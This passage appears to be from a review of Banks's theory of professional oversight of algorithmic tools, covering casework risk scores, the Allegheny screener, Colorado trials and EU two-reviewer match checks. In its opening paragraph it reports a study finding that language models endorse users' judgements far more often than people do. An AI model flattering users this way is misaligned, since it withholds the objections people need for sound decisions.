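A confident risk score or a fluent answer may make staff less likely to consult a colleague. Banks cites a study in which leading language models endorsed users' judgements 49% more often than people did. A caseworker who asks a chatbot for a second opinion may therefore hear fewer objections than a colleague would raise. Banks also wants professionals to help developers choose data and monitor models, which could reveal errors that no one would notice in a single case. For example, the Allegheny screener who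 knew that a father was in jail could have helped the developers check how often the tool counted absent relatives.

Banks offers a theory of oversight but doesn't test it, and the evidence from casework is mixed. Teams used a score well in one Colorado trial, but in another they mostly defended their earlier decisions against it. Colleagues can challenge a mistaken decision or reassure one another that it is right.

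For certain systems that identify people remotely, such as by their faces, Article 14 requires two people to verify each match separately before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border uses. If each reviewer misses 20% of false matches and their errors are independent, both will miss only 4%, but if the second reviewer always defers to the first, both will miss 20%.

Separate checks protect that independence but leave out the discussion that Banks values. Reviewers could record their own judgements first and then discuss any disagreement. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning the same cases to pairs who work separately, pairs who talk from the start and pairs who talk only after each has made a judgement.
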